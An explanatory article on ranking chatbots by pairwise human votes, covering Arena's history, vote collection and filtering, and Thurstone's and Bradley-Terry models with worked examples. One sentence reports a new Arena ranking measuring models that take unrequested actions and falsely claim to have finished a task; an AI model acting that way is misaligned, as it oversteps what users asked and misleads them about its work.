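# Pairwise human-preference comparisons of chatbots and the Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Luce models

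## What pairwise preference evaluation measures

Pairwise preference evaluation ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they like better. A person types a prompt, reads the answers of two chatbots side by side and picks one. Each comparison is called a battle, and the person's choice is called a vote. A statistical model then turns many votes into one score per chatbot, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

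The method predates chatbots. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a theory of comparative judgment in 1927. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a general theory of choice in 1959. Arena computes its rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*.

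### Answers without a key

Most tests of language models, the systems that write a chatbot's answers, use a program to check each answer against a stored key or, for computer code, to run it on test cases. These tests are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they work very well for questions with one correct answer, such as a sum or a historical date. They work poorly for requests like a wedding toast or a complaint to a landlord. A good toast can be short or long, funny or tender, and no key could list every acceptable version.

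In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that describes the platform's method, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they built it partly because a definitive right answer to many complex tasks is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist. They also objected to fixed sets of questions because, once public, the questions can end up in the training data for later models, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Visitors to the platform, by contrast, submit new prompts every day.

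LMSYS, the research group behind Arena, had earlier used OpenAI's GPT-4 to evaluate its own chatbot, Vicuna. In Arena's launch post, the group wrote that this did not solve the problem of rating chatbots at scale and adding new ones.

### Comparing instead of marking

People use the scale differently when they mark answers out of ten. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons instead because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard.

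Asking people to pick the better of two answers keeps differences in their strictness from distorting the result. Suppose Ana, a strict marker, would give two answers 6 and 4, while Ben, a generous one, would give them 9 and 8. Both prefer the first answer. But on a busy website, Ana may score only the first and Ben only the second, so the worse answer wins by 8 to 6. If each of them sees both answers and picks the better one, both choose the first, because a voter's strictness affects both answers equally. The same holds for a voter who gets stricter over the evening.

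Pairwise comparison removes only the effect of a rater's strictness, though. If Ben prefers long answers, he will keep favoring the longer one, and comparing answers won't remove that bias.

Pairwise comparison also discards information about how much better one answer is than the other. A vote for a slightly funnier toast counts as much as a vote for sound advice over nonsense. If two chatbots both answer badly, one can still win, although Arena does offer voters a "both are bad" button. A ranking built from comparisons can therefore place one chatbot above another without showing whether either is good.

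Collecting many votes only partly restores the missing information about how much better one chatbot's answers are than another's. If 95 voters in 100 prefer chatbot A, nearly everybody notices and likes its advantage, but that advantage may be small, such as tidier paragraphs. A difference that matters a great deal to people, but on which they are evenly divided, gives 50 votes each way, the same result as no difference at all. The method measures how reliably people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, which is related to how much better they are but isn't the same thing.

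The ranking measures which answers people prefer, which is different from correctness because people may prefer an answer that is wrong (The Next Web, 2026).

### Win rate, odds and score

A vote is decisive if the voter picks one of the two answers as better. A chatbot's win rate is the share of its decisive votes that it won, so a chatbot that wins 60 out of 100 has a win rate of 60%. This observed rate estimates the chatbot's probability of winning, which is the rate it would approach if the battles continued forever under the same conditions.

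Odds express the same probability as a ratio, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. At 60% the odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.41.

| Probability of winning | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Log-odds are a more useful scale than percentages, which bunch up near 100%. Going from 90% to 99% is a smaller step in percentage points than going from 50% to 60%, but it multiplies the odds by 11, while the other step multiplies them by only 1.5. Log-odds have no upper limit. They are also symmetrical, so the two sides of a contest that splits 90% to 10% have log-odds that differ only in sign.

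A score is the single number that a model assigns to each chatbot. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two chatbots' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. If A has a score of 2.2 and C has a score of 0, A's odds of beating C are about 9 to 1. Adding five to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter, so the scale has to be fixed by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one chatbot's score to zero.

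### Why raw win rates mislead

Chatbots could be ranked by win rate alone, without scores. The following invented example has three chatbots and no tied votes.

| Pair | Battles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1,000 | A wins 600, B wins 400 |
| B against C | 2,100 | B wins 1,800, C wins 300 |
| A against C | 100 | A wins 90, C wins 10 |

A won 690 of its 1,100 battles (63%), and B won 2,200 of its 3,100 (71%). B ranks first by win rate, even though A beat B head to head and did better against C (90% to 86%). B leads only because two thirds of its battles were against C, the weakest of the three, while nearly all of A's were against B.

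Arena's schedule is also uneven, by design. Chiang and colleagues concentrated battles on pairs of chatbots that perform about equally well, because their order is most in doubt. As a result, a strong chatbot mostly faces other strong ones, which lowers its raw win rate towards 50%.

With three chatbots, this can be fixed by calculating A's win rate against each opponent separately and averaging the two figures, then doing the same for B. A now gets 75% and B gets 63%, which is the right order. But this method needs a decent number of battles for every pair, and the number of pairs grows fast as chatbots are added. The 50 chatbots in Chiang and colleagues' data from January 2024 make 1,225 pairs, and 400 chatbots would make 79,800. The roughly 243,000 votes in that data averaged about 200 per pair but were spread unevenly. A newly added chatbot has also been compared with only a few of the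 others.

The Bradley-Terry model can predict how two chatbots would compare from their results against a shared opponent, even if they have never met. If the 100 battles between A and C are removed from the table, the remaining votes still show that A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 6 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 6, or 9 to 1. In log-odds, this is the sum 0.41 + 1.79 = 2.20. With C's score set to 0, B's score is 1.79 and A's is 2.20. These three scores reproduce every result in the table, including the A-C battles that were not used to calculate them.

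The odds multiply in this example because it was built that way, but real votes don't have to follow that pattern. C might be poor at most things but excellent at the kind of prompt A handles badly. A might then win only 70% of its battles with C, and no set of three scores would match all the results. That odds multiply is an assumption about how people choose, and a ranking depends heavily on it when most pairs of chatbots have not been compared directly.

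### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMSYS, a research collective with close ties to Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023. On 3 May, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena*, based on about a week of votes. It used the Elo rating system, which is also used in chess, and ranked LMSYS's own Vicuna first. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people.

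The project then separated from LMSYS in stages. In September 2024 it moved to its own website, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. In April 2025 it became a company, LMArena, under Berkeley researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang and their adviser Ion Stoica. It then had about a million monthly visitors, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. On 28 January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena.

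The latest count is from 29 June 2026, when Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations in *$100M in eight months*. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations produce no vote. The count covers the whole platform, which ranks image and video generators as well as chatbots, and no single leaderboard uses all 82 million votes. Angelopoulos put the audience at over 10 million visitors a month. By October the company claimed tens of millions, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

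Voting is free, and the company makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 for AI developers and businesses choosing between models. Customers get detailed analyses of how models perform, based on feedback from the site's users. Annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $100 million in June 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports the chief executive's caution that customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't recur automatically as a subscription would. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

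Arena ranks products made by some of the companies that pay it. This gives outsiders good reason to want the votes and calculations open to inspection, though it doesn't show that the rankings favor those companies. Arena releases part of its voting data to researchers, but not full conversation logs.

The company has also started to measure things other than preference. With the October funding, it published a ranking of how well models keep to what users want. According to IT之家, the ranking covers unrequested actions, misattributed words or facts, and false claims to have finished a task.

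### Three decisions behind a ranking

Anyone who ranks chatbots by human preference has to decide how to collect votes, how to model the noise in them, and how far to trust the resulting ranking.

Collecting votes involves choosing who votes, which prompts they vote on, which chatbots they compare, and what they know about the chatbots. Arena, for instance, hides the chatbots' names until after the vote and excludes votes cast with the names showing from its public rankings. A panel of paid doctors voting on medical prompts could rank the same chatbots quite differently without either ranking being wrong.

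Votes are noisy because people disagree with each other and because one person may choose differently on another day. A noise model is a formula for the probability that one option beats another under these conditions. The choice of formula sometimes matters less than one would expect. In the example above, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 90% of its battles with C, while a formula based on the bell curve, like Thurstone's, predicts 90.7%. A more serious worry with both formulas is that a single score per chatbot may be unable to describe the votes.

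How far the results can be trusted depends partly on the number of votes. A chatbot with a true 90% chance of winning will quite often win only 87 battles out of 100, or as many as 93. More votes reduce this kind of error, but not the errors caused by voters who click without reading or by a developer that tries many versions of a model and publishes the score of the luckiest.

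## Collecting the votes

### One battle from prompt to vote

A battle on Arena starts with a prompt the visitor writes, and the two chatbots' answers appear labeled Model A and Model B. A visitor who can't decide can send follow-up prompts, which the same two chatbots answer until the visitor votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected averaged 1.3 turns, a turn being one prompt and its answers, so most votes are based on a single turn.

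The ballot has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that LMSYS added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, in the site's first days. They studied Arena's public log of about 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters called 18.7% a tie and rejected both answers in 17.0%, which leaves 64.3% with a decisive vote.

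After voting and seeing the chatbots' names, the visitor can continue the same chat, but two newly drawn chatbots answer the next prompt.

Arena counts only anonymous votes toward its scores. In Side by Side mode, visitors choose the two chatbots themselves, so Arena leaves those votes out of the scores and keeps them for research. In Direct mode, visitors chat with one chatbot of their choice and normally don't vote, but Arena inserts battles into some of these chats and has counted votes from them since May 2026.

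### Other ways to run a comparison

Other projects have collected votes differently. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, compared seven systems that read text aloud in ten Indian languages. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, compared 28 chatbots in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. *Voting* sets out the rules of TTS Arena, a public website for English speech systems.

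| Project | Prompts | Voters | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Voter's own | Unpaid visitors | A, B, tie, both bad |
| Petrova and colleagues | Voter's own | 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK | A, B, tie |
| Anand and colleagues | 5,357 fixed sentences | 1,915 trained and paid native speakers | A, B, both good, both bad |
| TTS Arena | From a pool, if the vote is to count | Unpaid visitors with an account | A or B |

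### Own prompts or fixed prompts

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, and they ask about many topics. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest holding only about 1% of the prompts. In 2025, LMArena said that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh.

The drawback is that the apparent gap between two chatbots depends on what visitors ask about. Chiang and colleagues drew 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of an older GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Visitors who mostly asked for film recommendations would therefore have rated the two almost equal. Arena has responded by publishing extra rankings for particular kinds of prompt. One, introduced in November 2025, uses only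 expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total.

Some prompts are useless for comparing image generators. On Arena's image leaderboard, some users asked for a written résumé, requested a video or pasted in random text. In February 2026 Arena began to filter out such prompts, about 15% of the total. The scores of the stronger image generators then rose and those of the weaker ones fell, because votes on these prompts had been pulling scores towards the middle.

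Fixed prompts let researchers include difficult cases that website visitors seldom think of. Anand and colleagues included tongue twisters, formulas and sentences that mix English into an Indian language, and had language experts check every sentence. Speech 2.8 HD ranked fifth of seven systems overall but first on the sentences labeled as a stress test. An open website might never have collected enough such sentences to show this. But a fixed list covers only what its designers thought of, and theirs is public, so developers can train on it.

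TTS Arena lets visitors type any line they like, but it updates the public ratings only when they use an unedited line from the site's pool that nobody has used before. This stops a voter from moving the ratings with a line chosen because one particular system handles it badly, but it also excludes votes on the lines visitors most wanted to hear.

### Volunteers or recruited voters

Volunteers cost nothing and come in large numbers. LMArena also argued that unpaid voters take part out of genuine interest, and that its visitors include specialists whom no labeling firm could hire.

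These voters were not chosen to represent any larger group, though. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of the votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. (The log identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office.) Volunteers also have no particular reason to be careful. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings can become unreliable when only 10% of votes are of poor quality.

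Anand and colleagues could screen their voters before voting began. Candidates listened to a clean recording and a clearly degraded one and had to pick the better. Those who passed then had to justify their choices on further examples, and the successful ones received training. This process makes a vote much more likely to reflect what the person heard, but it doesn't make the group representative. Only 114 of the 1,915 voters, or 6%, were in the oldest age band, 40 to 65.

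To make their sample representative, Petrova and colleagues set up 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, collected a similar number of comparisons from each, and adjusted the results to match census data. Age made the largest difference. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Arena doesn't collect its votes by age group, so its ranking could change if the age of its visitors changed, even if the chatbots stayed the same.

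The choice of voters also affects the prompts. Petrova and colleagues let participants pick their own topics, and the most common were health (12.9% of conversations) and sports (8.8%). Only 2.4% were requests for technical help. Participants had to exchange at least three turns with the chatbots before voting, and the median was six, far more than on Arena. An automatic monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and anyone with three warnings had to leave.

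Participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes, so pay alone comes to about £53,000 for one session with each of the 23,404 people.

A small study can be enough to rank a few systems. Anand and colleagues recomputed their ranking from smaller groups of voters and compared it with the full one using Spearman's correlation, which measures agreement between two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical. About 100 voters were enough to reach 0.95 with all seven systems, but it took about 200 with only five. The measure probably explains part of this surprising result, since swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a list of seven but to 0.90 in a list of five. With 200 voters, the researchers needed about 1,000 different sentences for a stable order. These figures measure agreement with the study's own final ranking, so they can't reveal a bias that all its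 voters share. A panel of this size would also be much too small for Arena, which has had to rank hundreds of chatbots, many of them close together.

### Should the author of the prompt vote?

On Arena's chatbot leaderboards, the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers. This person knows whether an answer solved the problem. But each pair of answers gets only one opinion, so there is no way to tell an unusual taste from a widely shared one.

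In August 2025, Arena opened leaderboards for video generators based on votes from its server on Discord, a chat service, where members could also vote on pairs of clips made from other members' prompts. Arena revealed the generators' names after two votes and counted only the votes cast before that. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the main ranking used everyone's votes, while a separate one used only those of the prompts' authors. Arena dropped the separate ranking in March 2026 because video voting had moved to its website, where only a prompt's author could vote.

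Voters who didn't write the prompt are more useful for some tasks than for others. Anyone who speaks Tamil can hear whether a system read a Tamil sentence well, as the voters in the Indian study did with sentences they hadn't written. But someone comparing two replies to another person's complaint about a landlord doesn't know what happened or what the tenant wanted.

### Two buttons or four

When a ballot has only two buttons, every vote has a winner. TTS Arena uses this kind of ballot and doesn't allow skipping, though visitors have to listen to enough of both clips before they can vote. Some of those votes are bound to be guesses by people who heard no difference. Arena's four buttons let people vote without guessing, but more than a third of the votes in Chen and colleagues' data had no winner.

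The fourth button, "both bad", is the most disputed. ChuckMcSneed's *Add "both bad" option* requests one for Judge Arena, a site for comparing AI models that grade other models' answers. Another user agreed, having seen both models give 4 or 5 out of 5 to work that deserved a 2, with no way to report it. A member of Atla, the company behind the site, replied that A, B and tie already cover every case without overlapping, and that adding "both bad" would invite "both good", "both mediocre" and so on. The three options do cover every case when voters judge only which answer is better, but these users wanted to report that neither was good enough, and a tie can't express that.

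Votes depend on the question asked as well as the answer options. Petrova and colleagues asked five questions about each pair of chatbots. Participants declared a tie in 10% of cases when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when comparing trust, ethics and safety, which ordinary chats about sports or cooking rarely test. Anand and colleagues also asked about six specific qualities, such as pronunciation and liveliness, but showed these questions only after the voter had made a final overall choice. They wanted a first reaction, and feared that people who saw the detailed questions too early would reason their way to a different answer.

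### Choosing which chatbots meet

The simplest way to choose pairs is to draw them at random. Chiang and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule that sends more battles to the pairs about which another vote would teach the most. The rule sets the probability of drawing a pair in proportion to

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

where n is the number of battles the pair has had and V is the estimated variance of its results, a measure of how much they vary, which also allows for how often the site draws that pair. The first term is proportional to the width of the current confidence interval for the pair's win rate, the range that probably contains the true value. The second is what that width would be after one more battle. The difference is therefore the expected gain in precision from that battle.

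The gain falls quickly as battles accumulate. Suppose two pairs have equally variable results, but one has had 100 battles and the other 400. The formula makes the first pair about eight times as likely to be drawn next.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes when pairs were drawn at random and 4,400 with the adaptive rule. Estimating the chatbots' scores took 17,200 votes at random and 16,400 with the rule, so a leaderboard, which mostly publishes scores, gains little from it. The saving is smaller for scores because the rule is designed to estimate the win rate of each pair, whereas a score combines results against many opponents and can become precise even if some pairs have rarely been compared.

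Arena has since changed how it chooses which chatbots to show. In 2025 LMArena said it showed new chatbots more often, to rank them sooner, and top-rated ones more often, because visitors had come to try the best. Under the current policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public chatbot typically has the same chance of appearing, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard and the visitors' experience. Arena corrects for uneven appearances by reweighting the votes when it computes scores.

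The policy also restricts battles involving unreleased chatbots, which developers can test on the site under code names. Every battle must include at least one publicly available chatbot, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public ones.

### Removing votes before scoring

Arena doesn't use every vote it collects. In 2024, the site searched conversations for the names of chatbots and companies, such as Claude or OpenAI, and removed those that contained one. This test is crude because it also removes harmless conversations, such as a question about OpenAI's history.

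On 14 July 2025, Arena introduced a stricter procedure that uses a language model to detect prompts meant to reveal which chatbot is answering, such as "What is your name?". Arena discards those conversations and any associated ones. Fewer than 4% of votes came from these conversations.

On the same day, Arena strengthened its treatment of repeated prompts, which removed far more votes, around 10% of the total. The program counts how often each prompt occurs, treats the top 0.5% as high-frequency, and keeps only a limited number of battles for each of those. Without this limit, a riddle that thousands of people copy from social media could noticeably affect the ranking, and a developer could train a chatbot to answer it. However, the limit also makes the remaining prompts less like what people type, since some requests are common because many people need them.

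In September 2025, Arena also began to remove requests for images sent to chatbots that could only produce text, as well as votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In October it removed the rare battles between a chatbot and itself, which happened when the site briefly ran the same model through two connections.

On 13 January 2026, Arena finished rebuilding the program that processes its data. The new program applies these filters more consistently and also removes duplicate votes from the image and video leaderboards. Such changes can alter a chatbot's score even without new votes. Arena reported minimal changes in the rankings but warned that scores based on few votes could move more.

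### When a chatbot joins the leaderboard

Arena lists a chatbot once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. The chatbot must also be publicly available, whether as a download, through a paid API or as a service like ChatGPT, and must stay available for at least 30 days. Once Arena has started testing a public chatbot, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

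A chatbot that developers tested under a code name may already have its 1,000 votes at release. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked such a score "preliminary" until the chatbot has collected enough new votes as a public product, though the policy doesn't specify how many. Arena lets a developer publish a preliminary score up to two weeks before the full release if the developer confirms in writing that the tested chatbot is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the chatbot from the leaderboard and retests it.

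## Thurstone's model of noisy comparison

Votes on the same two chatbots are rarely unanimous, and a ranking method needs to account for the disagreement. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone explained similar inconsistency in how people compare weights, gray papers, handwriting samples or children's drawings. A person who compares the same two samples on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. Thurstone concluded that the person's reaction to each sample must fluctuate.

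### The discriminal process

Thurstone called this reaction the discriminal process. He chose a neutral name because the argument holds whether the reaction is mental, neural or chemical. An observer comparing two samples has a reaction to each and reports the sample with the higher reaction at that moment.

Suppose sample 1 usually strikes an observer as a 6 in quality and sample 2 as a 5. These usual reactions are the samples' scale values. In one comparison, sample 1 strikes the observer as a 5.2 and sample 2 as a 5.6. Thurstone called the departures from the usual reactions, here −0.8 and +0.6, discriminal deviations. The discriminal difference is 5.2 − 5.6, or −0.4. Because it is negative, the observer picks sample 2, even though sample 1 has the higher scale value.

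A sample's discriminal dispersion is the standard deviation of the reactions to it over many occasions. An ambiguous sample, such as beautiful handwriting in an unfamiliar script, has a large dispersion.

Thurstone could observe only people's choices, so to infer the rest he needed to specify the shape of the fluctuations. He used the normal distribution, or bell curve. For a single observer, he treated this as a definition, because nobody can inspect the observer's internal scale and the experimenter may therefore space it so that the reactions form a bell curve. The choice can still be tested, since the same spacing has to work for every sample. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), Thurstone reported that most of his experiments came reasonably close, though the bell curve failed for certain stimuli.

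### Deriving the law

Write S1 and S2 for the two scale values and σ1 and σ2 for the dispersions. If the two reactions are jointly normal, their difference is normal too, with a mean of S1 − S2. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2

The first two terms are both added because a fluctuation in either reaction changes the difference. In the last term, r is the correlation between the two deviations. If both reactions tend to rise and fall together, r is positive and the difference varies less.

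The observer picks sample 1 whenever the difference is above zero. How often that happens depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies from zero, a number Thurstone wrote as x12. A standard table converts x12 into a percentage: 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 97.7%. The table also works backwards, from an observed percentage to x12. Since x12 is S1 − S2 divided by the standard deviation of the difference, multiplying by that standard deviation gives the law of comparative judgment:

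S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

| Symbol | With handwriting samples | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Usual impression of each sample | Average impression that each chatbot's answers make |
| x12 | Normal deviate for the share of choices that favor sample 1 | The same, for the first chatbot's share of decisive votes |
| σ1, σ2 | Spread of impressions of each sample | Spread of impressions across answers, prompts and voters |
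| r | Correlation between the two deviations in one comparison | The same, within one battle |

In the handwriting example the gap is 1. If both dispersions are also 1 and r is 0, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Then x12 is 0.71, and sample 1 wins 76% of the time.

Statisticians call a model with normal noise a probit model. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, which has a very similar shape, as Tsukida and Gupta (2011) show in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*.

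### Cases I to V

The full law has too many unknowns to be useful. With n samples, we have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one equation. If each pair also has its own r, the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

| Case | What it assumes | S1 − S2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges each pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
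| II | Many observers judge each pair once; their impressions of a sample also form a bell curve | Same as Case I |
| III | r is zero | x12 √(σ1² + σ2²) |
| IV | r is zero and the dispersions differ only a little | 0.707 x12 (σ1 + σ2) |
| V | r is zero and all dispersions equal σ | 1.414 x12 σ |

Case I needs at least five samples, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. Case IV replaces the square root with a simple sum, which mattered when people did the arithmetic by hand. With dispersions of 1 and 1.5, the approximation is off by only 2%.

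Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful. He recommended Case V only for rather coarse work, and only after an experimental test of its assumption. Case V still became the popular version, and "Thurstone's model" now usually means Case V.

### Three chatbots on one scale

Suppose chatbot A beats B in 60% of their decisive votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 70%. Under Case V, the first two results are enough to place all three chatbots on the scale.

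The normal deviate for 60% is 0.253, and multiplying it by 1.414 gives a gap of 0.358 in units of the common dispersion. With C at 0, B is at 0.358 and A is at 0.717.

The third result serves as a check on the model. Dividing A's lead over C, 0.717, by 1.414 gives a deviate of 0.507, which corresponds to 69.4% in the table. The observed share is 70%, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Even with 1,000 votes on that pair, chance alone would typically shift the observed share by more than a percentage point.

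Thurstone argued in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929) that numbers count as a measurement only if the distances between them add up in this way, within observational error.

The choice of unit is a convention. Many programs set the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions to 1, rather than that of each impression. The factor 1.414 then disappears and A's lead over C becomes 0.507 instead of 0.717, but the predictions stay the same.

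### Chatbots that vary by different amounts

Case V can be wrong if some items have larger dispersions than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting samples with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The second is 1 unit better than the first, and the third is 1.5 units better than the second. The law then predicts that the better sample wins 71% of the time in both neighboring pairs, because the larger gap comes with proportionally larger noise. From these percentages, Case V would give equal gaps and predict that the third sample beats the first 87% of the time, while the full formula gives 84.5%.

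A chatbot that is very good on some prompts and very bad on others is erratic in this sense. The extra noise pulls all its win rates towards 50%, so Case V places it too near the middle. The statistician Frederick Mosteller proved in 1951 that, with the customary method of calculation, if only one item has an unusual dispersion, that item is misplaced but the others keep their proper spacing.

*Psychophysical Analysis* contains a simple test for equal dispersions. The test compares two items, a and b, with the same series of other items. For each of the other items, it plots the deviate from the comparison with a on one axis and the deviate from the comparison with b on the other. If the noise is normal, the points should form a straight line, and if the dispersions are equal, the line should have a slope of 1. The test is better at detecting unequal dispersions than at confirming that the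 noise is normal, since logistic noise would produce almost the same line.

Thurstone used this test on real choices in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He gave 250 high school pupils every pair from a list of 13 nationalities and asked which of the two they would rather associate with. The slopes weren't 1. Case V's predictions differed from the observed percentages by 3.6 points on average. Case III, which allows unequal dispersions, was off by 2.5 points, but it has twelve more adjustable numbers, so it would probably have fitted somewhat better anyway.

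### Wavering and disagreement

A 60% win rate for A over B could mean that every voter wavers, picking A six times in ten, or that 60% of voters always prefer A while 40% always prefer B. To tell these apart, a researcher would need the same people to judge the same answers repeatedly, which doesn't happen on Arena.

Thurstone first modeled one person whose judgments vary, then extended the law to a group in Case II. He acknowledged that this extension requires an extra assumption that people's opinions are normally distributed across the group, whereas for one observer the normal distribution holds by definition. He thought the assumption was safe for judgments of handwriting as long as the group wasn't "split in some curious way" by prejudices.

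He soon applied the method to questions likely to divide people. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, 266 students judged which of two crimes was more serious, for all 171 pairs from a list of 19. Thurstone called the step from one person to many "a weak point in the argument" and defended it by how well the results fitted. From the scale values and dispersions, he calculated that 83% would rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82% did. The error for some other pairs reached 8 or 9 percentage points. The scale also put rape above homicide, although 56% of the students had rated homicide as worse in the direct comparison. A chatbot can likewise win most of its battles against a rival and still rank below it, because its score also depends on how it does against everyone else.

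*An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) was a deliberately harsher test. Thurstone applied Case V to the preferences of 239 students with very mixed backgrounds, who compared 21 nationalities and races. The average error was 3 points. The students judged 21 of the pairs twice, and their two sets of answers differed by 2 points on average, so part of the error came from their inconsistency. The largest average error, 6 points, was for Jews, who made up 15% of the students and faced prejudice from many of the others. Thurstone suspected that attitudes towards them varied more than the model allowed, or even had two peaks.

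The average error was small, but it can be much larger when voters are divided. Suppose half of a site's voters see clear differences between three chatbots, with normal deviates of 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C, while the other half see no difference and choose at random. The first half prefer A to B 97.7% of the time and the second half 50%, which gives 73.9% overall. B beats C by the same margin. Case V adds the gaps implied by these overall percentages and predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. The real figure is 75%, because the first half choose A almost 100% of the time and the second half still choose it 50% of the time. Case V fits each half exactly but doesn't fit the combined votes. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that an average of Thurstone models for different types of people need not itself be a Thurstone model.

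### What the correlation does

Thurstone described two opposing influences on r. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, which makes r positive. But a very fine sample can make the other look worse by contrast, which makes r negative.

With equal dispersions, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r). In the table below, the gap stays at 0.358, as between A and B above, and only the correlation r changes.

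| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Win rate of the better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73σ | 58% |
| 0 | 1.41σ | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 79% |

A high correlation thus lets voters detect a small gap reliably, because most of the noise is common to both answers and cancels out.

Thurstone set the correlation r to zero from Case III onwards, partly to keep the arithmetic manageable. He also argued that contrast is weak for complex material such as handwriting, and weaker still when two samples are close in quality. But this gives little reason to ignore mood, which he had just said could make the correlation high.

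Mosteller (1951) showed in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* that Case V requires only equal correlations, not zero ones. If r is the same for every pair, the factor 1 − r is also the same and only changes the unit of the scale. Mosteller found equal correlations much more plausible than zero ones. A voter's generous mood is therefore harmless as long as it affects all chatbots alike.

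Unequal correlations are a real problem. Two versions of the same chatbot probably write similar answers and share many strengths and weaknesses, so r should be higher for them than for two unrelated chatbots. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found signs of this pattern in Arena's votes. They also proved that when correlations differ among three chatbots, giving each chatbot a single score cannot fit all three pairs except by coincidence.

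Votes on pairs also can't reveal the correlations by themselves. A win rate of 64% fits a gap of 0.358 with r at 0.5 and a gap of 0.507 with r at 0 equally well. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that this ambiguity remains however many pairwise votes there are, and that choices of the best of three options remove it. For example, three equally good chatbots split every pair 50-50, whatever the correlations. But if two of them are near-copies and voters choose the best of all three answers, the copies' perceived quality rises and falls together, so the third chatbot wins close to half the time instead of one time in three.

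### What varies in a chatbot battle

Thurstone's handwriting samples stayed the same from one comparison to the next, so all the noise came from the people judging them. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. On Arena, the prompt and the voter also change from battle to battle. The noise in Thurstone's formula has to cover all of this, along with each voter's own inconsistency.

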